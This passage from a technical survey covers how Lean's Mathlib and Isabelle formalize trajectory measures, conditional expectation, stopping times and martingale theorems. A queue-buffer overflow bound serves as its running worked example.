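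The state at tick i can be any point of the circle outside Cᵢ. The intended process picks a point t uniformly at random and repeats it at every tick. For the first n ticks, t only has to avoid C₁, …, Cₙ. Infinitely many disjoint rotated copies of C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ fit on the circle, so this union cannot contain any set of positive length. The rest of the circle therefore has outer length 1, meaning that every measurable set containing it has length 1. Sparre Andersen and Jessen use outer length to define the probabilities for each finite set of ticks, and these probabilities are consistent.

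No t can be the state at every step of an infinite run, because t would have to avoid every piece and the pieces cover the circle. So no run belongs to all of the events "the first n states are all equal", even though each has probability 1. A probability measure on runs would therefore have to give the empty set probability 1, which is impossible.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem does not apply here because the kernels it requires do not exist. The kernel for tick 2 would have to repeat the point from tick 1, but that point may lie in C₂, where the state at tick 2 cannot be. Sparre Andersen and Jessen noted that the extension works when suitable conditional probabilities exist, an observation they shared with Doob. No model of a real device would have state spaces like these, but a theorem in Lean has to exclude them explicitly or avoid them by starting from kernels.

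### An agent and an environment that remember everything

So far the buffer has had only one rule. Suppose a controller now decides at each tick whether to leave the buffer open or throttle it, and both its decision and the chance of a gain can depend on earlier ticks. After two gains in a row, the controller throttles with probability 0.9, and otherwise it leaves the buffer open. A gain has probability 0.4 when the buffer is open and 0.2 when it is throttled. Blocked senders try again, so the probability rises to 0.5 on an open tick right after a throttled one.

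Two kernels describe each tick. The agent's kernel, or policy, maps the history to a distribution over actions. The environment's kernel maps the history and the chosen action to a distribution over observations. Their composition-product is a single kernel from the history to the next action-observation pair. Applying `traj` to the composed kernels, together with a distribution for the first pair, gives one measure on infinite sequences of pairs.

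The probability of a finite history is then the product of an agent part and an environment part. For two gains followed by a throttled loss, the agent part is 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the environment part is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.128 = 0.1152. Changing the controller changes only the agent part, so the same traffic model can be used to compare many controllers.

*Bandit algorithms in Lean*, by Degenne and Rauber, provides this construction for proofs about learning algorithms. Their library, LeanBandits, defines separate structures for the algorithm and the environment, and a function, `stepKernel`, that combines them. Degenne and Rauber also prove that the distribution over runs is unique. Uniqueness is useful for a safety claim because a bound proved for the sequences that `traj` produces also holds for any other process, on any probability space, that follows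 the same algorithm and environment.

The agent can be a search algorithm instead of a controller. *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (2025) uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem for an algorithm that samples points of a function one after another, with the function in place of the environment. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) likewise derives the distribution over an agent's runs from kernels that depend on its history. Deriving the distribution is safer than assuming it, because an assumed distribution might be unrelated to the agent.

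Murjani and Patel study a limit on what can be learned from data about an environment with memory. If two models give the same environment part to every history that the policy can produce, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them. For example, we can't learn whether throttling works from the logs of an operator who never throttled the buffer. A policy can even visit every state without producing data that distinguishes the models. In one of their examples, the agent can wait or run. One model stores the first observation and outputs it when the agent runs, while the other always outputs the result of a fair coin toss. An agent that always waits reaches every state of the model with memory but never learns which model is right.

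Murjani and Patel proved both the general result and this example in Lean without a trajectory measure. Each statement concerns finite histories, so finite lists and sums were enough and the proofs stayed short.

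## Conditioning on the past

Under the buffer's trajectory measure, the expected contents after two ticks are 2.6. An operator who has seen the first tick can refine this estimate. If the buffer went up to 4, the expected contents after the next tick are 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. If it went down to 2, the expected contents are 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The conditional expectation of X₂ given the first tick is the random variable with value 3.8 on UU and UD and 1.8 on DU and DD.

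### Two properties that define conditional expectation

One could try to define conditional expectation by restricting to the observed event and dividing by its probability. This fails when the observation is, say, an exact temperature, because each exact value usually has probability 0. The general definition therefore avoids division. Let m be a σ-algebra of some of the events, and let f be integrable, meaning that |f| has a finite expectation. A conditional expectation of f given m is an integrable function g with two properties:

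1. g is measurable with respect to m.
2. ∫_A g dP = ∫_A f dP for every event A in m.

For the buffer, m consists of the four events that an observer of the first tick can recognize. The first property makes g constant on {UU, UD} and on {DU, DD}, and the second determines the two constants. The integral of X₂ over {UU, UD} is 5 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.52, and this event has probability 0.4, so g is 1.52/0.4 = 3.8 there. The same calculation gives 1.8 on {DU, DD}. Taking A = Ω recovers the overall mean, 0.4 × 3.8 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.6.

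The definition determines g only almost surely. Suppose g and h both satisfy it. The set where g > h belongs to m, so g − h has integral 0 over it. Since g − h is positive on that set, the set must have probability 0, and so must the set where h > g. Conversely, g still satisfies the definition if we change it on an event in m that has probability 0. For example, if the buffer never gained items, {UU, UD} would have probability 0, and g could take any constant value there.

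The tower property follows from the definition. If m₁ is contained in m₂, conditioning f on m₂ and then on m₁ gives the same result as conditioning on m₁ alone. Every event in m₁ is also in m₂, so neither step changes the integral over that event.

### How Lean and Isabelle construct it

To prove that such a g exists, Mathlib starts with functions whose square is integrable. These form a space, L², in which the inner product of two real functions is the expectation of their product. The functions that are measurable with respect to m form a subspace, and g is the orthogonal projection of f onto it, so g has the smallest mean squared error of all predictions of f that use only the information in m. The error f − g is orthogonal to every function in the subspace, including the one that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, which gives the second property.

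Some integrable functions are not in L², such as a delay with a finite mean and infinite variance. Ying and Degenne therefore use the projection only for indicators, like the one for A above, and then extend the result to finite sums and to limits, as *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* describes. Mathlib's integral needs the same extension, so they wrote it once for both and could reuse many proofs about integrals. The values of f can lie in any Banach space (a complete normed vector space), so one can condition a list of queue lengths as a single object.

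Isabelle's original version of conditional expectation, by Sébastien Gouëzel, covers only real functions and uses the Radon–Nikodym theorem. Let ν(A) = ∫_A f dP for each A in m. Then ν(A) is 0 whenever P(A) is 0, so the theorem provides a density g, measurable with respect to m, with ν(A) = ∫_A g dP. The construction is short, but the theorem fails for measures with values in some Banach spaces.

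Keskin's bachelor's thesis, *On the Formalization of Martingales* (2023), extends Gouëzel's version to separable Banach spaces, those with a countable dense subset. Keskin approximates f by functions with finitely many values and shows that their conditional expectations converge in mean. A subsequence then converges almost surely to the conditional expectation of f. The uniqueness proof above does not carry over, because "g > h" has no meaning for vectors, which have no natural order. Keskin instead uses a theorem from a textbook by Serge Lang: if the average of a function over every event of positive probability lies in a closed set, the function almost surely takes values in that set. Applying this to g − h and the set {0} gives g = h almost surely.

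In Lean, `P[f | m]` stands for the conditional expectation of f given m. If f is measurable with respect to m, Mathlib returns f itself rather than a function almost surely equal to it, which makes rewriting easier. If f is not integrable, the result is usually 0, a default similar to the one for integrals. For quantities that may be infinite, such as a running time, Mathlib has a separate version, `P⁻[f | m]`, which takes values from 0 to infinity and does not require integrability.

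### From expectations to whole distributions

If f is the indicator of an event B, its conditional expectation is the conditional probability of B. For a fixed outcome ω, we want these probabilities to form a measure as B varies. A regular conditional distribution is a Markov kernel that gives such a measure for each ω. For the buffer, `traj` already provides one, since it maps a history to a distribution over whole runs.

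Such a kernel may not exist. The conditional probability of each B is arbitrary on some set of probability 0, and according to Mathlib's documentation, this set can depend on B. There are usually uncountably many events B, so these sets together may cover all of Ω.

For example, let ω be a uniformly random point in the interval [0, 1]. Some subsets H of the interval are so irregular that both H and its complement have outer length 1. One can extend the uniform distribution so that H has probability 1/2 and is independent of all Borel sets, which are the sets generated by intervals. The conditional probability of H given the Borel sets is then 1/2. But single points are Borel sets, so a regular conditional distribution would almost surely have to put all its probability on ω. It would then give H probability 1 if ω is in H and 0 otherwise, which contradicts the value 1/2, so no regular conditional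 distribution exists.

This cannot happen in a standard Borel space, which is a measurable space isomorphic to a Borel subset of a Polish space. On the real line, for instance, it is enough to choose the conditional probabilities of the half-lines (−∞, q] for rational q. Since there are countably many of these, they all increase with q outside a single set of probability 0, and together they determine a measure. Mathlib's kernel for conditional expectations, `condExpKernel`, requires Ω to be standard Borel.

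The space of the buffer's runs meets this condition. In continuous time, the space of all functions from times to real numbers does not, but the space of continuous functions does, because it is Polish.

### Filtrations and what a process may depend on

A filtration assigns a σ-algebra F_t to each time t, with F_s contained in F_t whenever s ≤ t. For the buffer, F_n consists of the events that depend only on the first n ticks.

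A process is adapted if its value at each time t is measurable with respect to F_t. The contents of the buffer are adapted. A process is predictable if its value at each tick n + 1 is measurable with respect to F_n, which is a stricter condition. Decisions to throttle the buffer have to meet it, because the operator decides whether to throttle during tick n + 1 knowing only the first n ticks.

Continuous time has no previous step, so the general definition of a predictable process uses a σ-algebra on pairs of a time and an outcome. The sets (t, ∞) × A with A in F_t, and {0} × A with A in F₀, generate it. The indicator of (t, ∞) × A changes from 0 to 1 just after time t if A has happened. Keskin noted in 2023 that Mathlib had only the discrete-time rule, which requires the value at step n + 1 to be Fₙ-measurable. *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* adopts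 the general definition and derives the discrete-time rule from it. At step n + 1, the generator (k, ∞) × A reduces to A if k ≤ n and to the empty set otherwise, and both are in Fₙ.

A process is progressively measurable if, for each t, its value at times s ≤ t is jointly measurable in s and the outcome, using only events in F_t. Every predictable process is progressively measurable, and every progressively measurable process is adapted. In discrete time, adapted processes are always progressively measurable, but in continuous time they may not be.

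In discrete time, the value of a process at a random time T is always measurable, because it is the sum over n of Xₙ times the indicator of T = n. The lecture notes *Continuous time stochastic processes* warn that this can fail in continuous time. For example, let U be a point chosen uniformly from [0, 1], and let V be a subset of [0, 1] too irregular to have a length. Let X_t be 1 if t = U and t is in V, and 0 otherwise. For each fixed t, X_t is either always 0 or the indicator of U = t, so it is measurable. But X_U is not measurable, because it is 1 exactly when U lies in V, and this is not an event.

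### Stopping times, including infinite ones

A stopping time is a random time τ for which the event τ ≤ t belongs to F_t for every t. The first tick at which the buffer holds 8 items is a stopping time, but the tick before the buffer fills is not.

Each stopping time τ has a σ-algebra, F_τ, which represents what the operator knows at time τ. An event A is in F_τ if "A happens and τ ≤ t" is in F_t for every t. If τ is the first tick when the buffer holds 8 items, "the buffer fell to 1 before reaching 8" is in F_τ, but "the buffer fills later" is not.

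Mathlib's first version of stopping times, from 2022, required them to be finite, but the buffer may never reach 8. Setting τ to an arbitrary value such as 0 on those runs does not work, because the event τ ≤ 0 would then include all of them, and nobody can tell at tick 0 which runs will never reach 8. Ying and Degenne therefore gave their first-entry times a deadline, which served as the value if the process had not arrived by then.

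Mathlib now lets stopping times take the value ⊤, which stands for infinity. Its documentation gives the example of the first heads in an endless series of coin tosses, which almost surely comes but need not. The definition of F_τ now also requires A itself to be an event, since the conditions for finite t leave the part of A where τ is infinite unrestricted. Besides `hittingBtwn`, the version with a deadline, Mathlib has `hittingAfter`, which is ⊤ if the process never arrives. The buffer claim can use it directly:

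```
P {ω | hittingAfter X {10} 0 ω ≠ ⊤} < 5 / 100
    -- "The first tick from 0 on with 10 items is not infinite"
    --   has probability below 5%.
```

A drawback of the change is that the value of X at time τ makes no sense when τ is infinite, so Lean uses the value at an arbitrary time instead. Anyone auditing a claim about a stopped value should check whether τ is finite.

Mathlib has also changed the meaning of "adapted". In 2022 it meant that each value was strongly measurable, a condition that involves a topology on the states. Mathlib now calls this "strongly adapted", and its `Adapted` requires only ordinary measurability. The two conditions agree for real-valued processes. The theorem that first-entry ticks are stopping times, renamed in January 2026, needs only the weaker condition, so it applies to states with no chosen topology, such as labels.

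In Isabelle, by contrast, Hölzl's *Stopping Time* allows times from any linearly ordered type, so a user who needs infinite stopping times can choose a type that includes infinity.

### Equalities at uncountably many times

Suppose that Y_t is always 0, and that Z_t is 1 at a single instant U, chosen uniformly from [0, 1], and 0 at all other times. At any fixed time, Y and Z are almost surely equal, but the probability that they are equal at all times is 0. If the value 1 means a failure, Z is certain to fail at some instant, although Y never fails.

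In Lean, the difference is the order of two symbols, where `∀ᵐ ω ∂P` means "for almost every outcome ω":

```
∀ t, ∀ᵐ ω ∂P, Y t ω = Z t ω   -- At each time, Y and Z are almost surely equal.
∀ᵐ ω ∂P, ∀ t, Y t ω = Z t ω   -- Almost surely, Y and Z are equal at all times.
```

In discrete time, the two statements are equivalent, because the union of a sequence of events with probability 0 also has probability 0. In continuous time, the second implies the first, but not conversely. Each conditional expectation has its own exceptional set, so a proof that uses one at each instant can run into this problem even without an unusual process like Z.

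Y and Z also have the same joint distribution at any finite set of times, so the Kolmogorov extension theorem gives them the same trajectory measure. That measure is not defined on the event that a process never fails because, as *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* points out, an event in its σ-algebra can depend on at most countably many times.

The usual remedy is to require continuous or at least right-continuous paths. Two right-continuous processes that are almost surely equal at each rational time are almost surely equal at all times simultaneously, since the rational times are countable and the value at any other time is a limit from the right of values at rational times. Keskin's *Theory Stochastic_Process* puts the quantifiers in the order this argument needs, requiring almost every path to be right-continuous at all times.

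### First-entry times in continuous time

In discrete time, a process has entered a set by time n if it was in the set at one of the times 0 to n. This event is a finite union of events, so the first-entry time is a stopping time. In continuous time the union is uncountable, so this argument does not apply. According to Mathlib's documentation, its theorem that first-entry times are stopping times covers only discrete time so far.

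Suppose a tank holds 5 litres until noon and then, with equal probability, starts to fill or drain at a steady rate. Let τ be the infimum of the times at which it holds more than 5 litres. If the tank fills, τ is noon, and otherwise τ is infinite. At noon the tank holds 5 litres in both cases, so an observer cannot yet tell whether τ has come, although they can at any later time. Therefore τ is not a stopping time.

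A right-continuous filtration solves this problem. A filtration is right-continuous if F_t = F_{t+} for every t, where F_{t+} is the intersection of all F_s with s > t. Replacing each F_t by F_{t+} puts the event "the tank fills" into the σ-algebra for noon, which makes τ a stopping time.

In discrete time, the intersection of all σ-algebras after time t is F_{t+1}, so replacing F_t with that intersection would let an observer learn each step's result one step early. Marion (2025), in *Right-continuous filtration*, proposed a definition for Lean that takes the intersection only at times that are limits of later times and keeps F_t unchanged at all others.

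The time at which a process first enters a set may not be a stopping time, even if the filtration is right-continuous. The outcomes for which the process enters the set before time t are the projection onto Ω of a set of pairs (s, ω), and the projection of a measurable set may not be measurable. For example, some Borel set S in the square [0, 1] × [0, 1] has a projection onto the second side that is not Borel. Let Ω be that side, let every F_t consist of its Borel sets, and let X_t(ω) be 1 if (t, ω) is in S and 0 otherwise. The filtration is constant, so it is right-continuous, and X is progressively measurable. But the set of outcomes for which X ever reaches 1 is the projection of S, so it is not an event.

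This projection lies between two Borel sets whose difference has probability 0. A filtration is complete if F₀ contains every subset of every event with probability 0, and completing the filtration therefore makes such a projection an event. *Filtrations and Adapted Processes* (2009) calls right-continuity and completeness together the usual conditions. Under these conditions, the first-entry time of a progressively measurable process into any Borel set is a stopping time by the début theorem.

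*Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* gives a plan for a Lean proof that includes an argument Richard Bass published in 2010 and corrected in 2011. The argument starts with products K × C, where K is a compact set of times up to t and C is in F_t. The projection of such a product is C, or empty if K is empty. By compactness, finite unions of these products and limits of decreasing sequences of such unions also have projections in F_t. Bass shows that every measurable set of pairs contains limits of this kind whose projections have nearly the same outer probability as the projection of the whole set. The union of a sequence of these projections differs from the full projection only by a subset of an event with probability 0. That subset is in F_t by completeness, so the full projection is too.

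The plan also includes a longer route through Choquet's capacitability theorem. It shows that, for every finite measure, the projection is measurable up to a set of measure 0. This helps when comparing several probability measures on the same Ω, because a filtration that is complete for one measure may not be complete for another.

The slides *Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026), from a project meeting on January 30, list the début theorem as "in progress? stalled?". They state the theorem for right-continuous filtrations without mentioning completeness. Completeness may have been implicitly assumed, but without it the process built from S above is a counterexample.

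Many safety claims in continuous time do not need the début theorem. Suppose every path is continuous and the dangerous states form a closed set. Then the process has reached that set by time t exactly when the infimum of its distances from the set at rational times up to t is 0. This condition involves only countably many times, so the first-entry time is a stopping time without extra assumptions about the filtration.

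## Proving that a process is a martingale, stopping it and taking its limit

Finding a function of the buffer's contents that is a martingale helps prove the buffer claim. Evaluating this function when the buffer stops gives the probability of failure.

### Martingales, submartingales and supermartingales

A process X is a martingale with respect to a filtration F if it is adapted, every X_t is integrable, and E[X_t | F_s] = X_s almost surely whenever s ≤ t. X is a submartingale if "=" is replaced with "≥", and a supermartingale if it is replaced with "≤". A gambler's wealth is a martingale if the game is fair, a submartingale if it favors the gambler and a supermartingale if it favors the house. In discrete time, it is enough to check the relation between consecutive times, because the tower property extends it to all later times.

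The buffer's contents are a supermartingale, since their expected change is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per tick while the buffer runs and 0 afterwards. The expected contents therefore never exceed 3, so the probability p that the buffer is full satisfies 10p ≤ 3, which gives only a weak bound of 30%.

A power of the contents works better. For z^X to be a martingale, z has to satisfy 0.4z + 0.6/z = 1, which has the solutions 1 and 1.5. The first gives a constant process. For the second, the expected next value from a state x between 1 and 9 is

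0.4 × 1.5^(x+1) + 0.6 × 1.5^(x−1) = 0.6 × 1.5^x + 0.4 × 1.5^x = 1.5^x.

In states 0 and 10 nothing changes, so 1.5^X is a martingale. It starts at 1.5³ = 3.375.

Mathlib's definition of a martingale has two parts:

```
StronglyAdapted ℱ X ∧                      -- X i uses only what is known at time i, and
  ∀ i j, i ≤ j → P[X j | ℱ i] =ᵐ[P] X i    --   for i ≤ j, the expectation of X j given

--   what is known at time i is a.s. X i.
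```

*A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* points out that Mathlib's definition of a martingale does not list integrability as a condition. The omission is harmless because the other conditions imply it. If X i were not integrable, Mathlib would set P[X i | ℱ i] to 0 by default. The martingale equality with j = i would then make X i almost surely 0, and therefore integrable. This argument does not work for inequalities, so Mathlib's definitions of submartingales and supermartingales include integrability.

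Isabelle had martingales before Lean did. *Formalizing the Cox-Ross-Rubinstein pricing of European derivatives in Isabelle/HOL* (Echenim, Guiol and Peltier, 2018) uses them in a model where a share price rises or falls by a fixed factor at each time step. Suppose a price of 100 can go to 120 or 90 and there is no interest. The price is a martingale if a rise has probability 1/3, and the fair price of an option to buy at 100 is its expected payoff under that probability, 20/3. The formalization covers real-valued processes in discrete time and includes only the theory that pricing requires.

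In a thesis that also appeared as *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), Keskin set out to reproduce Mathlib's introductory file on martingales. The formalization includes continuous time and allows σ-finite measures, where most of Mathlib's lemmas required finite ones. Keskin proved the basic properties and left the major theorems for later.

### Stopping at a random time

Let τ be the tick at which the buffer fills or empties, and let h be the probability that it fills. At τ, the martingale is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.665 if the buffer is full and 1 if it is empty. If its average at τ is still 3.375, then

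57.665h + (1 − h) = 3.375, so h = 2.375/56.665 ≈ 4.19%.

A martingale has the same average at every fixed time, but its average at a random time τ can be different. Suppose a gambler bets 1 euro on a fair coin and doubles the stake after each loss until the first win. That win recovers all earlier losses plus 1 euro. The gambler's net winnings are a martingale that starts at 0, but they equal 1 at the first win, which almost surely comes. If the gambler has to quit after n tosses, the average is 0 again, because the gambler is 1 euro ahead with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and has lost 2ⁿ − 1 euros with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

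The optional stopping theorem gives conditions that rule this out. *Polynomial Invariants for Probabilistic Transition Systems with Unbounded Support* (2026) collects many versions. For a martingale X and a stopping time τ that is almost surely finite, E[X_τ] = E[X₀] if at least one of the following holds:

- τ never exceeds some fixed N.
- Up to time τ, |X| never exceeds some fixed C.
- τ has a finite expectation, and the expected size of each step, given the past, never exceeds some fixed C.
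- X is uniformly integrable, a condition defined below.

The doubling strategy meets none of these conditions. It takes only two tosses on average, but the stakes and the possible debt are unbounded. For a nonnegative supermartingale, E[X_τ] ≤ E[X₀] holds without further conditions.

Small stakes don't guarantee that a gambler's average fortune on stopping equals the starting fortune either. *Multiple testing* (2026) considers a gambler who starts with 100 euros and may go into debt. Suppose the stake is always 1 euro on a fair coin. A gambler who stops after three wins in a row has 100 euros on average, while one who stops on reaching 200 euros has 200. Both stopping times are unbounded, but the first has an expectation of 14 tosses and the second has an infinite expectation.

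### Which versions are formalized

Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* covers bounded times in discrete time. If X is a submartingale and τ ≤ π are stopping times that never exceed N, then E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_π]. Paulson (2026), in *The Fair Games Theorem*, has the same result in Isabelle. Claude translated it from Mathlib, and Paulson polished the translation by hand. The proof writes the difference as a sum of single steps:

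X_π − X_τ = Σ 1{τ ≤ i < π} (Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ), summed over i < N

Whether the stopping times τ and π have occurred by time i is known at time i, so the event τ ≤ i < π is in Fᵢ. On any event in Fᵢ, a submartingale's expected step from time i to i + 1 is at least 0, so the sum of these expected steps is also at least 0.

Both libraries also contain the converse. Given an event A in Fᵢ, let τ be i on A and i + 1 elsewhere, and let π always be i + 1. The inequality E[X_τ] ≤ E[X_π] then reduces to ∫_A Xᵢ dP ≤ ∫_A Xᵢ₊₁ dP, which is the submartingale property for one step.

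The buffer's τ is not bounded, so its user has to apply the theorem to the earlier of τ and n, then let n grow. For every n, the average of 1.5^X at that time is 3.375. Nine losses in a row, which have a probability of about 1%, are enough to empty the buffer from any running state. The probability that it is still running after 9k ticks is therefore at most 0.99^k, which tends to 0. Since the martingale stays below 58, the running states' contribution to the average also tends to 0, and h equals 2.375/56.665.

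The 5% safety bound can be proved without proving that the buffer ever stops. The martingale is at least 1 in every state, so if pₙ is the probability that the buffer is full at tick n, then 57.665pₙ + (1 − pₙ) ≤ 3.375. Each pₙ is therefore at most 4.19%, and so is their limit h.

Mathlib's *Optional sampling theorem* gives a conditional version. If τ is a bounded stopping time and σ is any stopping time, the value of a martingale X at the earlier of the two is E[X_τ | F_σ]. Let σ be the first tick at which the buffer holds 8 items. By the same limiting argument, the probability that the buffer fills after reaching 8 is (1.5⁸ − 1)/56.665, or about 43.5%.

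In November 2025 Mathlib had the sampling theorem for martingales but not for submartingales. In the discussion *Optional sampling for submartingales* (Marion, 2025), Marion suggested proving it for submartingales first and deducing the rest. Degenne replied that this would not cover Mathlib's theorem, because a martingale with values in a Banach space without an order is not a submartingale. He proposed deducing the submartingale case from the martingale theorem through Doob's decomposition, and posted a proof sketch by GPT-5 that Ying checked and found correct.

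In continuous time, stopping a martingale at a bounded stopping time may not give a martingale. The process Z from the previous section is 1 at a single random instant U between 0 and 1 and is 0 at all other times. If the observer knows U from the start, then U is a bounded stopping time, and Z is a martingale because at each fixed time it is almost surely 0. But Z stopped at U stays at 1 from U onward, so it is not a martingale. Requiring right-continuous paths excludes such examples. In April 2026 the plan in *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean* included the statement, not yet proved, that stopping any martingale gives another martingale, with no condition on the paths. Z is a counterexample to that statement.

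Optimal stopping is the separate problem of choosing the best time to stop. Claude wrote a Lean formalization of *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026) from the paper's proofs, and it takes a theorem about optimal stopping as a hypothesis. The supplement lists this and four other assumed results, none of which `#print axioms` would show. The formalization also led to improvements in three parts of the paper.

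### The largest value up to a deadline

Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a nonnegative quantity is large at one fixed time. Doob's maximal inequality extends this to all times up to a deadline. If f is a nonnegative submartingale and A is the event that f reaches ε at some tick from 0 to n, then

ε · P(A) ≤ ∫_A fₙ dP ≤ E[fₙ].

The proof stops f when it first reaches ε, or at n if it has not reached ε by then. On A, the stopped value is at least ε, so ε · P(A) is at most the integral of the stopped value over A. By optional stopping, the expectation of the stopped value is at most E[fₙ]. The stopped value equals fₙ outside A, so subtracting the integral outside A from both expectations shows that the integral of the stopped value over A is at most the integral of fₙ over A. Therefore, ε · P(A) is at most the integral of fₙ over A.

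Applied to 1.5^X with ε = 57.665, this bounds the probability of filling by 3.375/57.665, or about 5.85%, which is too weak for the safety claim. The process 1.5^X − 1 is also a nonnegative martingale, and it gives 2.375/56.665, the exact probability. The first choice loses precision because it ignores the value 1 that the martingale still has when the buffer is empty. The bound does not depend on n, so it also holds with no deadline. (Ville's inequality, which the section on certificates covers, gives the bound without a deadline directly.)

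Doob's Lᵖ inequality follows from the maximal inequality. For p > 1, it bounds the pth moment of the largest value by (p/(p − 1))ᵖ times the pth moment of fₙ. In December 2025, Mathlib's documentation still listed the inequality as future work.

### Counting upcrossings to prove convergence

A sequence of numbers can fail to converge either by running off to infinity or by going back and forth forever. To control the second, fix numbers a < b and let U_N be the number of times that a submartingale f has gone from a or below to b or above by tick N. Doob's upcrossing inequality is

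(b − a) · E[U_N] ≤ E[(f_N − a)⁺], where y⁺ is the larger of y and 0.

The proof of the upcrossing inequality treats g = (f − a)⁺, which is also a submartingale, as the price of a share. A trader buys when g is 0 and sells once it reaches b − a. Each completed upcrossing earns at least b − a, and an unfinished one cannot lose money because the share cost nothing. A second trader holds the share whenever the first does not, and earns at least 0 on average because g is a submartingale. Together they earn g_N − g₀, so the first trader's average profit is at most E[g_N].

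For the buffer, setting a = 1.5³ and b = 1.5⁶ makes an upcrossing a climb from 3 or fewer items to at least 6. In the limit, the right-hand side is (57.665 − 3.375) × 4.19% ≈ 2.28, and b − a is about 8.02, so the expected number of such climbs is at most 0.284.

Ying and Degenne needed almost 100 lines of Lean to prove the seemingly obvious fact that f crosses from a to b exactly as often as g crosses from 0 to b − a. The proof is long because the crossing times are defined in terms of each other. They rearranged the textbook proof to use as few facts about these times as possible. Lean also defines the supremum of an unbounded set of natural numbers as 0, so a process with infinitely many upcrossings would have been counted as having none. They avoided this by converting the counts to numbers from 0 to infinity inclusive before taking the supremum.

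Doob's first convergence theorem follows. Suppose f is a submartingale and E[|fₙ|] never exceeds some fixed R. For each pair of rational numbers a < b, the expected number of upcrossings is finite, so the number of upcrossings is almost surely finite. There are countably many pairs, so almost surely f upcrosses no interval [a, b] with rational endpoints infinitely often, and it either converges or tends to plus or minus infinity. By Fatou's lemma, the expectation of the lower limit of |fₙ| is at most R, so infinite limits have probability 0.

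This gives a second proof that the buffer almost surely stops. The martingale 1.5^X is bounded, so it almost surely converges. If the buffer ran forever, its contents would change by 1 at every tick, and 1.5^X could not converge.

In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022), Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues had already proved almost-sure convergence in Rocq. They needed it for Dvoretzky's theorem, which implies the convergence of many algorithms that learn from noisy data, including forms of gradient descent. While formalizing an extended version of the theorem, they found that Dvoretzky's proof never uses one of his measurability assumptions, so they dropped that assumption.

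Mathlib's version of the martingale convergence theorems came with about 9,200 lines of supporting theory, including conditional expectation and stopping times. It defines the limit as `limitProcess` instead of only stating that one exists, which makes the limit easier to use in later proofs. If the process has no limit, `limitProcess` is 0, another default for an auditor to watch for.

Keskin (2024), in *Doob's Upcrossing Inequality and Martingale Convergence Theorem*, formalized the result in Isabelle, mostly following the Lean proofs. He first had to add first-entry times and simplify his earlier definitions. The theorem in *Theory Doob_Convergence* assumes only that E[fₙ⁺] is bounded. For a submartingale, this also bounds E|fₙ|, because |fₙ| = 2fₙ⁺ − fₙ and E[fₙ] is at least E[f₀].

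### When the averages converge too

Almost-sure convergence does not ensure that expectations converge to the expectation of the limit. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro and bets everything on a fair coin at each toss. After n tosses the gambler has 2ⁿ euros with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise nothing. The wealth is a martingale with expectation 1, but it almost surely converges to 0.

Uniform integrability excludes this. A sequence of integrable functions fₙ is uniformly integrable if the contribution of large values, E[|fₙ| · 1{|fₙ| ≥ C}], tends to 0 as C grows, at the same rate for all n. The gambler's sequence is not uniformly integrable, because for every C some n has 2ⁿ ≥ C, and for that n the large values contribute the entire average of 1.

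By Doob's second convergence theorem, three conditions on a martingale f are equivalent:

1. f is uniformly integrable.
2. f converges in mean, which means that E[|fₙ − g|] tends to 0 for some integrable g.
3. There is an integrable g with fₙ = E[g | Fₙ] almost surely for every n.

The first theorem provides the limit, and Vitali's convergence theorem, which Ying and Degenne had to formalize beforehand, shows that the process also converges to it in mean. The third condition follows from the second because, for m ≥ n, conditioning fₘ − g on Fₙ gives fₙ − E[g | Fₙ]. Conditioning cannot increase the mean absolute value, so E[|fₙ − E[g | Fₙ]|] is at most E[|fₘ − g|], which tends to 0 as m grows.

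Analysts use a weaker definition of uniform integrability, which requires only that events of small probability contribute little, at the same rate for all n. If there is only one outcome and fₙ = n, the analysts' condition holds because the only event with probability below 1 is empty, but the averages are unbounded. Mathlib calls the weaker notion `UnifIntegrable` and the stronger one `UniformIntegrable`, and a reader of a formal statement could easily confuse them.

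The stronger definition at first required every function in the sequence to be strongly measurable. This was too strict when Ying and Degenne used it for the strong law of large numbers, because a function can have the same distribution as a strongly measurable one without being strongly measurable itself. They changed the definition to require only that each function be almost surely equal to a strongly measurable one.

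Isabelle had no theory of uniform integrability in March 2024, so Keskin proved only the first convergence theorem. The abstract of the Archive's entry, *Doob Convergence*, still described only that theorem in January 2026.

Let g be integrable and measurable with respect to F_∞, the smallest σ-algebra that contains every Fₙ. By Lévy's upward theorem, E[g | Fₙ] converges to g almost surely and in mean. In the proof, the second convergence theorem gives a limit g′, and g and g′ have the same integral over every event in every Fₙ. Dynkin's theorem extends this equality to all events in F_∞, so g and g′ are almost surely equal.

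If g is 1 when the buffer fills and 0 otherwise, then E[g | Fₙ] = (1.5^Xₙ − 1)/56.665 is the risk an operator would calculate after n ticks that the buffer will fill. This risk starts at 4.19%, rises and falls with the buffer's contents, and almost surely ends at 100% or 0%.

### Separating drift from chance

Many useful processes are not martingales, but any adapted, integrable process X in discrete time is the sum of a martingale M and a predictable process A with A₀ = 0. This is Doob's decomposition. A adds up the expected steps:

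Aₙ = Σ E[Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ | Fₖ], summed over k < n

The difference between the martingales of any two such decompositions is a predictable martingale. A predictable martingale is almost surely constant, because its next value is already known and so equals its conditional expectation, which is the present value. Keskin proved this in Isabelle. The difference starts at 0, so the two decompositions agree.

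The buffer's contents fall by an average of 0.2 per tick until τ, so the martingale part is the contents plus 0.2 times the number of ticks run so far. Its average stays at 3. When the buffer stops, the average contents are 10 × 4.19% ≈ 0.419, so the expected running time is (3 − 0.419)/0.2, or about 12.9 ticks.

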